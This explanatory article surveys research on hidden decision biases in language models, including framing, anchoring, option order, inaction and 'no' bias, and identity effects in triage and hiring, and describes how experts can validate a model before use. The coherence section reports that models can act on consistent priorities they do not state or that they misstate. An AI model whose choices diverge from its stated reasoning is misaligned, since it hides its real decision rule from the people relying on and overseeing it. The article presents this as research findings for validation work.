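# Hidden decision biases in large language models and how domain experts can validate a model before use

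## What it means for a language model to decide, and to be biased

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Organisations now use these models both to write and to help make decisions, such as whether to refer a patient, approve a loan or block a payment. A decision bias is a systematic, repeatable shift in a model's choices away from a stated standard, so the same choice can be biased by one standard but not by another.

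### How a model comes to make a choice

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers and on human raters' comparisons of answers. The weights then usually stay fixed, and users steer the model with a prompt, which contains the instructions, the facts of the case and the question. The model computes a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

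No one has to specify at any stage how much worse a missed illness is than a needless referral. A model picks up its leanings in other ways. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) traces them to word prediction, since a model reproduces the patterns that recur most in its training text. If male names occur near the word "philosopher" more often than female names, a model will tend to describe a philosopher as a man, even if no author ever wrote that women cannot be philosophers. Such stereotypes are social biases. Models can also show cognitive biases, which are departures from sound reasoning that people show too, such as preferring whichever option sounds more hopeful.

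*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), identifies two more sources of cognitive bias. Most models process each word using only the words before it, which favours some orderings of the facts over others regardless of the training text. Fine-tuning on human raters' judgements can also amplify the raters' own biases.

Whether a model's output amounts to a decision depends on what people do with it. Sometimes a model only answers a question. For example, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a particular condition, which does not commit anyone to an action. A model can also recommend an action that a person then approves or rejects. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), Utah authorised such a system in October 2026 for first prescriptions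 of acne medicine, with a doctor reviewing every case.

In the third use, the model acts alone, and a pilot in Utah is designed to reach that stage. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some existing prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. Under the plan described in *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, involving a clinician only when its rules require one. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

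Many systems do something between answering and recommending. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions that people make with a model's help and identifies 17 roles for the model, including giving a second opinion, playing devil's advocate, and helping a person reason without giving a verdict. It also tests different roles on real clinical cases and finds that the choice of role can change the model's output. But most evaluations use plain question-answering, so a high score on exam questions is weak evidence of how well the same model will advise people, and weaker evidence of how well it will act alone.

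### Bias, noise and plain error

Consider a hospital assistant, a model that reads a family doctor's letter and recommends either referral to a specialist or no referral. Specialists agree that one particular patient needs referral. The hospital runs the letter through the model 100 times, and the model recommends referral 80 times. The other 20 answers are errors. Nothing in the letter changed between runs, so their cause is noise: random variation in a model's choices on the same case, with no consistent direction. (On a patient who did not need referral, the same randomness would produce some needless referrals.)

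Now someone adds a sentence to the letter saying the patient prefers morning appointments. In 100 more runs, the model recommends referral only 30 times. Chance could easily move the count by five or ten, but not by fifty. If the sentence lowers the referral rate for other patients too, the hospital has found a decision bias.

Some errors are neither noise nor bias. Suppose the model misreads an oddly typed blood count in one letter and recommends no referral in all 100 runs. The mistake isn't noise, because it repeats, and it isn't a bias if the model's mistakes on other letters follow no pattern. Formatting the letter better may be enough to fix it.

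The practical trouble is that noise can pass for bias when a tester runs each case once. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, met this when they studied whether models change their probability estimates once a prompt mentions costs. They asked for each probability five times without any costs, averaged the answers, and compared the average with the single probability that the model gave alongside its decision. Even a perfectly steady model would show some gap, because of random sampling. They calculated the average gap to expect from sampling alone:

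√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of the probabilities that the model gives alongside a decision, and σ_A is the spread of a single answer given without a decision. If both are 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 4.4 points, so an observed average gap of 4 points would not be evidence of a shift. Turning the randomness off would be simpler, but according to the same paper, commercial models often run at a hidden setting that the user cannot change.

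### Four standards

The morning-appointment example relied on invariance, the standard that a decision should stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Testers check this with a matched-pair test, in which they give the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compare its decisions. They can do this without knowing the right answer, but they need enough knowledge of the field to tell which details are irrelevant, since a patient's age or occupation may matter for one illness and not for another.

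Accuracy measures how well decisions match outcomes, in this case whether the patient turned out to be ill. It is the standard closest to what patients care about, but outcomes become known late, and sometimes never. For example, a patient who isn't referred may not get the test that would have found the disease.

Agreement with experts is quicker to measure. The model's score is the share of cases in which its decision matches that of a panel of specialists or a guideline that specialists wrote. The remaining standard is equal treatment of groups, which can mean that two patients who differ only in sex or ethnicity get the same recommendation, or that ill patients in each group run the same risk of a missed referral. A model can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. The reference standard is whatever testers score a decision against, such as an outcome, a guideline or a panel's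 agreed judgement.

These standards can conflict. Dentella and colleagues use the familiar example of one treatment with a 10% mortality rate and another with a 90% survival rate. The rates are equivalent, yet most people prefer the treatment described by survival. Suppose specialists share this preference, and 70 in 100 choose an operation when they read about survival but only 45 in 100 when they read about mortality. A model can agree with the majority each time only by recommending the operation in one version and advising against it in the other, which breaks invariance. If it gives the same advice in both, it must disagree with most of the specialists in one of them. Further training cannot remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which standard takes priority.

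Dentella and colleagues conclude more broadly that removing a cognitive bias never yields a neutral model, because every correction assumes a view of which outcome is better. They add that a mental shortcut may serve people well in one setting and badly in another. A physician, for example, may deliberately describe a treatment by its survival rate to give a frightened patient hope. This is a convincing argument against the idea of a model that is unbiased for every purpose. It is a weaker argument against correcting a bias for one defined task, where the people responsible can name and defend the standard they want. Few hospitals, for example, would want the wording of a letter to determine who sees a specialist.

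### When to refer

To name such a standard for the hospital assistant, one has to say how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Referring a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs c_FP, which covers the wasted appointment and the worry. Failing to refer an ill patient is a missed illness and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing on this scale, since it counts only what is lost compared with the right choice. The expected loss of an action is the cost of its possible mistake multiplied by the probability of that mistake:

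Expected loss of referring = (1 − p) × c_FP

Expected loss of not referring = p × c_FN

Referral is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, that is, when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

Refer when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then c_FN = 9, c_FP = 1, and the threshold is 0.1. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, the expected loss is 0.8 with a referral and 1.8 without one, so the assistant should recommend referral. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 0.95 with a referral and 0.45 without one, so the assistant should not recommend it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c_FN to c_FP, so values of 900 and 100 would give the same result.

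*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two such thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the test is worth its risks.

The cost function is the relative weight given to each possible error, and these weights determine the decision threshold even if nobody chose them. A model that recommends referral only above a 0.5 probability of illness is acting as if a missed illness and an unnecessary referral were equally bad. If ten patients each have a 30% chance of illness, then by the hospital's weights, sending them all home has an expected loss of 27 (three missed illnesses at 9 each), and referring them all has an expected loss of 7 (seven unnecessary referrals at 1 each). The model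 would send all ten home, which is the worse choice, even if its probability estimates were perfect.

When the costs aren't stated, the rule doesn't determine a decision. Yamin and colleagues tested this situation by replacing one of the costs in a prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, for example that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. A hospital creates the same situation when it asks a model whether to refer a patient without stating the costs. If the model answers anyway, it has in effect used its own costs, which researchers can try to estimate from its choices.

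### Coherence, and what stays latent

A model is coherent when its beliefs, preferences and choices agree with one another, whether or not any of them are right. In their February experiments on diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues ask only whether a model acts as if it held the probability it reports, so "belief" here doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

Suppose the hospital has given the assistant its weights of 9 and 1. If the assistant puts the chance of illness at 30% and recommends no referral, it is incoherent, because the recommendation does not follow from its own estimate. If it puts the chance at 2% and recommends no referral, it is coherent, even if the patient's real chance is 30% and the advice is dangerous. Coherence cannot by itself prevent harm, because it depends only on whether the recommendation follows from the model's estimate, not on whether the estimate is accurate.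 In their work on training, Yamin and colleagues taught models to act on their own probability estimates and deliberately did not correct those estimates against actual outcomes.

A latent bias is a decision bias that a model's ordinary answers, refusals or stated reasons do not reveal. For example, the assistant might refer fewer patients whose letters mention morning appointments, while its explanations list only symptoms. Latent coherence means that a model's choices reflect consistent priorities that it does not state, or misstates. If an assistant states that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but reliably switches to referral when the probability of illness reaches 0.5, it has a consistent priority that differs from the stated one. Economists call a priority inferred from choices a revealed preference. The gap between a model's statements and its choices can be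 measured. In the diagnosis experiments, models' actions carried information about the patient's condition that their stated probabilities left out, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

### Validation, and who does it

Domain-specific validation means testing a model's judgement on the decision it will be used for, in the same population and setting. Three parties can do it. The developer knows the model best but has an interest in a good result. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital, has the local patients and records and will have to deal with the model's errors. Domain experts, here the physicians who make referral decisions, can say which details are irrelevant, what the right answer is and how much worse one mistake is than another.

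The Utah pilot shows how unevenly this work can be divided. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the results for the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state also began an independent review. According to Perrone, the programme's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards.

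The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors. This figure measures the system against the expert standard, but it counts a dangerous renewal and a needless refusal equally. If doctors would approve 97% of requests anyway, a program that approved everything would score just as well. The individual disagreements are more informative. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It also relays a warning from researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that some of the medicines need regular blood tests to be safe, and nothing in the public documents shows that the system has access to a patient's results. A physician who renews thyroid medicine would think to ask about those results, but a test that included only the information the system already receives would never reveal that they were missing.

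## How wording and order change a model's decision

A model can change its decision when the facts of a case stay the same and only the presentation changes. Researchers have studied five such effects closely: framing, anchoring, option order, a preference for inaction and a tendency to answer "no". They adapted most of the experiments from psychology, and most are matched-pair tests. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues wrote 13,465 test prompts for *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024).

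### Framing

A framing test presents the same outcomes as gains in one prompt and as losses in another. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, a safe programme saves 200 people for certain. In the loss version, the same programme lets 400 people die for certain. The alternative in both versions is a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. A model should choose the safe programme equally often in both versions.

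All six models changed their choices depending on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. Across four similar scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run with gain wording and in 38% of runs with loss wording. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash (97% against 70%) and largest for Llama 4 Maverick (84% against 5%). Each model saw each prompt 30 times, with the two options in random order, so neither noise nor option order can explain gaps of this size. The researchers also surveyed 198 students. When students had read little or nothing beyond the scenario, their gap was 19 points, but they all saw the gain scenarios first, so the comparison with the models is rough.

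Models in practice often have more to read than a short scenario, so Chandramouli and Gernand let the models open up to four short notes on matters such as cost, timing and side effects before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, so part of GPT-4.1's improvement may come from having a new reason to choose the safe option.

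The effect looks milder when a model can answer "uncertain". Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, with pairs such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of the matched pairs, but only 0.63% switched between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" on the gain version to "no" on the loss version. If a hospital sends uncertain cases to a specialist and takes no further action on a "no", the wording still determines which patients get a second look.

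The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models a set of management decisions, and the frame moved the choices of all seven in the opposite direction from the usual human pattern. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues on 20 models, in which the frame swayed conversational models but not reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An organisation therefore can't predict from human psychology how its model will react to a frame.

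### Anchoring

An anchor is an irrelevant number that pulls an estimate towards itself. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model estimating how common a disease is. One prompt first asks whether the figure is more or less than 80%, and the other starts with a low number. The estimate should be the same, but it is higher after the high number. In the paper's tests of anchoring and three related biases, such triggers moved the answers of three models by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale.

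Kraishan tested six biases, including anchoring, with 30 scenarios. Each had a plain version and a version with an irrelevant cue, and the model answered by picking a numbered option from a scale. The bias score was:

s = k × (average option with the cue − average option without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If a cue moves a model's average answer from option 4 to option 7 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.3. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that shifted answers in the same direction as people's.

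More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. In all four model families, the reasoning model shifted slightly more than its counterpart without reasoning, though chance could explain the difference. Kraishan had more success with a simpler measure, telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring then fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but five scenarios are too few to rule out luck.

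Findings on anchoring in stronger models are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, and a third in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor number.

### The order of options

Here the two prompts contain the same options in a different order. A model that prefers product X when it comes first should still prefer X when it comes second. In the CogBias tests, the choice depended on the order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so noise is an unlikely cause.

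The same three models also answered multiple-choice opinion questions and picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. This is weaker evidence of an order effect, because the first option may simply be the more sensible answer. Repeating the questions with the options swapped rules out that explanation.

Order also affects how a model interprets evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of ten models that searched for information before answering a question. The first page of results always held the same documents, one supporting the right answer, one a wrong answer and one neither. Swapping the positions of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers changed how often nine of the models adopted an answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence at the start, the order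 made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. A hospital assistant that looks up a patient's records one at a time may therefore be more affected by the order of the records than one that gets the whole file at once.

### Preferring inaction, and answering "no"

Suppose an employee discovers fraud and asks a model, "Should I report it?" In a separate conversation, the employee asks, "Should I keep quiet about it?" Consistent answers would be yes to one question and no to the other. A model that tends to answer "no" answers no to both, which means keeping quiet in the first conversation and reporting the fraud in the second.

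A model biased toward inaction answers no when asked whether to act and yes when asked whether to refrain. These answers are consistent, so flipping the question cannot expose the bias. Researchers can look for it by comparing dilemmas in which acting breaks a moral rule with dilemmas in which acting upholds one. The answer should depend on how the rule weighs against the benefit, but a model with this bias favours inaction in both kinds of dilemma. Psychologists call this omission bias, and people show it too.

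In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct answered the same 22 problems as 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models endorsed inaction in the dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule. They were also more altruistic than people in the other nine problems.

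In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models still preferred inaction and also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. People's answers stayed relatively stable. In a third study, with 491 people, the models showed both tendencies again on everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that the team had not examined whether such advice influences the people who receive it.

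Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how strongly ten newer models lean towards "yes" or "no", using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model scores −1 if it always answers "no", +1 if it always answers "yes", and 0 if it changes its answer correctly when the question flips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning switched off. Huang also varied which answer the prompt listed first, and found that −0.70 of this score came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards whichever answer was listed last.

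GPT-5.6-Luna, a later model, scored only −0.08 and would pass an ordinary flipped-question test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant "yes", the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had a weaker form of this bias, while Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of any kind. The tendency to answer "no" is therefore not common to all language models, and a newer model may have a different bias that the ordinary test doesn't detect.

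Huang also found that presentation matters most in close cases, and described the pattern with a formula:

Probability of choosing an action = σ((θ ± m) / s)

θ is how much higher the model rates the action than its alternative when it scores both on a numerical scale, and m is the size of the presentation's effect. The sign is plus when the presentation favours the action and minus when it favours the alternative. A small s means the model switches sharply from one choice to the other. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

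With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a model that rates both courses equally (θ = 0) chooses the action 73% of the time under one presentation and 27% under the other. If it clearly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The same m therefore has a much smaller effect when the model has a clear preference. This may partly explain the large gaps in the outbreak scenario, where both programmes save 200 people on average. It also means that a hospital could test its assistant on textbook cases, find no effect, and still have a model whose borderline referrals depend on wording.

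### How common the effects are, and whether reasoning removes them

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and prepared every resulting scenario at five levels of detail. They collected more than 2.8 million responses. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses were consistent with a bias.

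A response counted as biased in these percentages is not necessarily a bad decision. In one example, a model can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the sure 100 counts as biased, although a cautious person could defend it. The percentages also can't be compared directly with the framing gaps above, because the researchers classified each response on its own and did not measure a shift between two versions.

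In the study, larger models tended to give fewer biased answers, and more detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%. The exception was overattribution, the habit of blaming a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain. More detailed prompts made it worse by up to 8.8%.

Single prompts may also give a misleading picture of a model in conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models with and without an earlier message from the user. Even a neutral message increased the measured bias in seven of them, by as much as a quarter for Llama-3.1-8B, and reduced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. (These researchers, Kraishan and the CogBias team all took test items from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, so their results are not fully independent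 of one another.)

Reasoning models can still show bias in medical decisions. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians on ten scenarios. The models saw versions designed to trigger a bias, and one model avoided six of the ten biases. Others persisted across models, including the decoy effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one more attractive, and the post hoc fallacy, which is the assumption that whatever came before an event caused it.

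The model that avoided six biases also gave answers that varied little between runs. This consistency reduces noise, but it can make a matter of judgement look settled. The models' answers also differed significantly from the physicians' in every scenario. The models therefore fail if judged by agreement with experts, but the disagreement alone doesn't show who was right.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reports a similar test on 1,273 clinical cases, in which reasoning versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B did not consistently prevent bias either. Reasoning seems to be more effective at reducing bias from the form of the answer. In Huang's experiments, it brought Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, however, it nearly eliminated the bias towards the last answer but left the bias towards the word itself.

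### When new labels reverse the result

In many of these experiments, the model answers with a single word or letter. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that such answers can be badly misleading. They repeated an experiment by Takemoto in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must decide which of two groups should survive. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 judged 50,000 scenarios by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Its choices seemed to show preferences on nine factors, including the victims' age, sex and social status.

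Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. The original scenarios did not have the same mix of victims under each label, which helps explain how a preference for a label can look like a moral preference. If the second case spares young people more often than the first, a model that always picks the second case will seem to value youth. With balanced scenarios, several of the preferences disappeared in some models, which had in effect been choosing at random.

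Because of this objection, a claim about a model's values can't rest on one set of labels in one order. The objection applies much less to the framing gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found, because they shuffled the options, so a preference for one letter would affect both wordings equally. It also doesn't invalidate the order effects in CogBias, which are direct measurements of the problem that Oh and Demberg describe.

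Cheung and colleagues' finding on inaction is also fairly robust, because it persisted when they reworded the questions. Their "no" effect needs a narrower description, because Huang's results show that some of a model's apparent bias toward the word "no" can be a bias toward the last answer listed.

Oh and Demberg go further and conclude that the models they tested can't make consistent moral judgements in these dilemmas, although the models were highly accurate across different prompts in cases without a real dilemma. Their conclusion looks too strong for newer models. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and the decisions closely matched numerical ratings that the models had given separately. The newer models mostly had a stable judgement, and forcing them to answer in one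 word distorted it.

### Where the effects come from

Pretraining is one likely source of such biases, because a model can copy people's choices without the reasons behind them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how far this copying goes in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a safe amount in one of the currencies and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The models took the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people were said to prefer, though this preference weakened as following it cost more.

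In a second experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, because the currencies are equal in value and anyone would rather have 12 than 11, but the models still favoured Tenits.

The remaining experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers express it as a ratio, λ, where λ = 2 means that losing $5 feels as bad as winning $10 feels good. Models read the abstracts of three research reviews, which put λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed, even though the abstracts described it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about a bias could help spread it.

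That is possible, but the experiments show models copying from a prompt, which is different from learning during training. In the last experiment, the models were also instructed to use only the information in the text, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with such papers in its training data and one without.

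The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed a strong preference for inaction and a strong tendency to answer "no". Centaur's results show that not all fine-tuning produces these biases. The researchers conclude that the biases probably arise when companies train a model to behave as they and their users think a good chatbot should.

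Human ratings are poorly suited to catching this problem. A rater who compares two replies to "Should I report it?" doesn't see how the model would answer "Should I keep quiet about it?", and either reply may look sensible on its own. Maier similarly argued in the interview with Dolan that developers need both ratings and systematic tests for inconsistent answers.

The Llama comparison covers one model family and two biases, so it can't establish where framing or anchoring comes from. Order effects may also come from the way models process text from left to right, which Song and colleagues describe. The earlier studies that Kraishan reviews also had mixed results. One team found that some intuitive errors of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while another found that fine-tuning on instructions introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked. Because fine-tuning can add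 or remove biases, an organisation can't assume that an updated model will behave like the version it tested.

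## How a described person's identity changes the decision

The last section covered changes in wording that leave the facts of a case the same. A person's identity is one of those facts, and it may or may not matter to the decision. Testers can isolate its effect with matched-pair tests, which change only one detail about the person, such as sex, ethnicity or income.

Social scientists used such tests on people before anyone used them on language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) cites an experiment in which hiring managers responded differently to résumés depending on details such as the applicant's name and address, although the managers' survey answers showed no such bias.

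Suppose the hospital assistant refers a male patient in 60 of 100 runs and an otherwise identical female patient in 45. To find out which label changed the decision, testers can add a version of the letter that gives no sex. If the assistant refers that patient in 60 runs too, the word "female" lowered the rate. Testers must also choose how to signal the identity. Replacing "James" with "Emily" changes the patient's sex, but a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, and the model may react to any of them.

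### Identical symptoms, different patients

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. According to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*, each case came in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's race, income, housing status, gender identity or similar details. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six per model for each version of a case.

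Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, while low-income patients were more likely to get basic tests or none. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. Study co-author Eyal Klang, quoted by TechTarget, said that commercial and open-source models behaved alike.

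Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes the researchers' two baselines: physicians' judgements, and each model's answer to the same case without an identity label. Comparison with the unlabelled case shows that the label changed the decision. The physicians' judgements help to show whether the change made the decision worse. Its direction alone doesn't settle this, because more urgent care could help a homeless patient whose illness has gone untreated, but a needless invasive procedure carries risks. Neither baseline shows what later happened to a patient.

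### Stigma in the medical record

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested models against patients' actual outcomes. The researchers used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models predicted which patient was more likely to get worse and chose who should have priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three identified the higher-risk patient much more often than by chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (20 October 2026).

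The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main results. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals, turning the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was worse than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

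That last result is hard to interpret because the two wordings don't always state the same facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which an emergency physician would read as two different patients. But injecting heroin that day is, if anything, a reason for more concern, so the difference hardly justifies moving the patient down the queue.

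In the UT Southwestern study, adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm. This doesn't contradict Omar and colleagues, who counted any change in a recommendation, including extra care. The UT Southwestern team looked for changes that disadvantaged a patient who was about to get worse. The team also used different models, and its results varied strongly between models. First author Philip Jarrett concluded that hospitals should test each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

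*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) also found no significant effect of race or gender. It tested OpenAI's consumer health service in January 2026, when the service ran on a small GPT-5 reasoning model. With 960 responses, the test could have missed a modest bias. If the responses were split evenly between two groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about six percentage points, although a matched-pair analysis can detect smaller gaps. A larger problem was that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

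Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide a bias. If a model lowers the priority of Black women by six points and raises that of Black men by six points, the average effect of race is zero. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined combinations of sex and race in emergency triage.

### Hiring gaps that cancel out

Opposite gaps also largely cancelled out in a hiring study that *PNAS* published on 16 November 2026. Six models each generated 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total, and the researchers assigned the applicants' gender at random. Models then scored the applications and suggested pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations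 and higher in some female-dominated ones.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the gender gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In recommended pay, the gap averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Even differences this small can put someone below a cut-off. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. If 10,000 women applied for such jobs, 480 fewer would reach the next stage than among 10,000 men.

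Some of the bias entered before any model scored an application. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the remaining text with 81% accuracy. Bias in writing résumés can also compound bias in scoring them. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary women that made them younger and less experienced, then rated older men highest, even when the résumés started from the same information. A tester who only swaps the name on a finished résumé would miss the bias added during writing, because the invented lack of experience looks like a legitimate reason for a lower score.

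Telling the models to be neutral barely helped. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Supplying specific details of education and experience worked better, since the models had less to invent, but some differences in assessment remained. The experiments used English text and the US labour market, and did not track real hires. Gender gaps also appear in advice to applicants. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate got different salary advice depending on gender.

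### Stereotypes about invented groups

Models could have learned all of these biases from their training text. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago ruled out that source by inventing the groups. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes their game, in which models assigned candidates to jobs and learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. Each candidate belonged to one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki, and all candidates were equally likely to succeed in any job.

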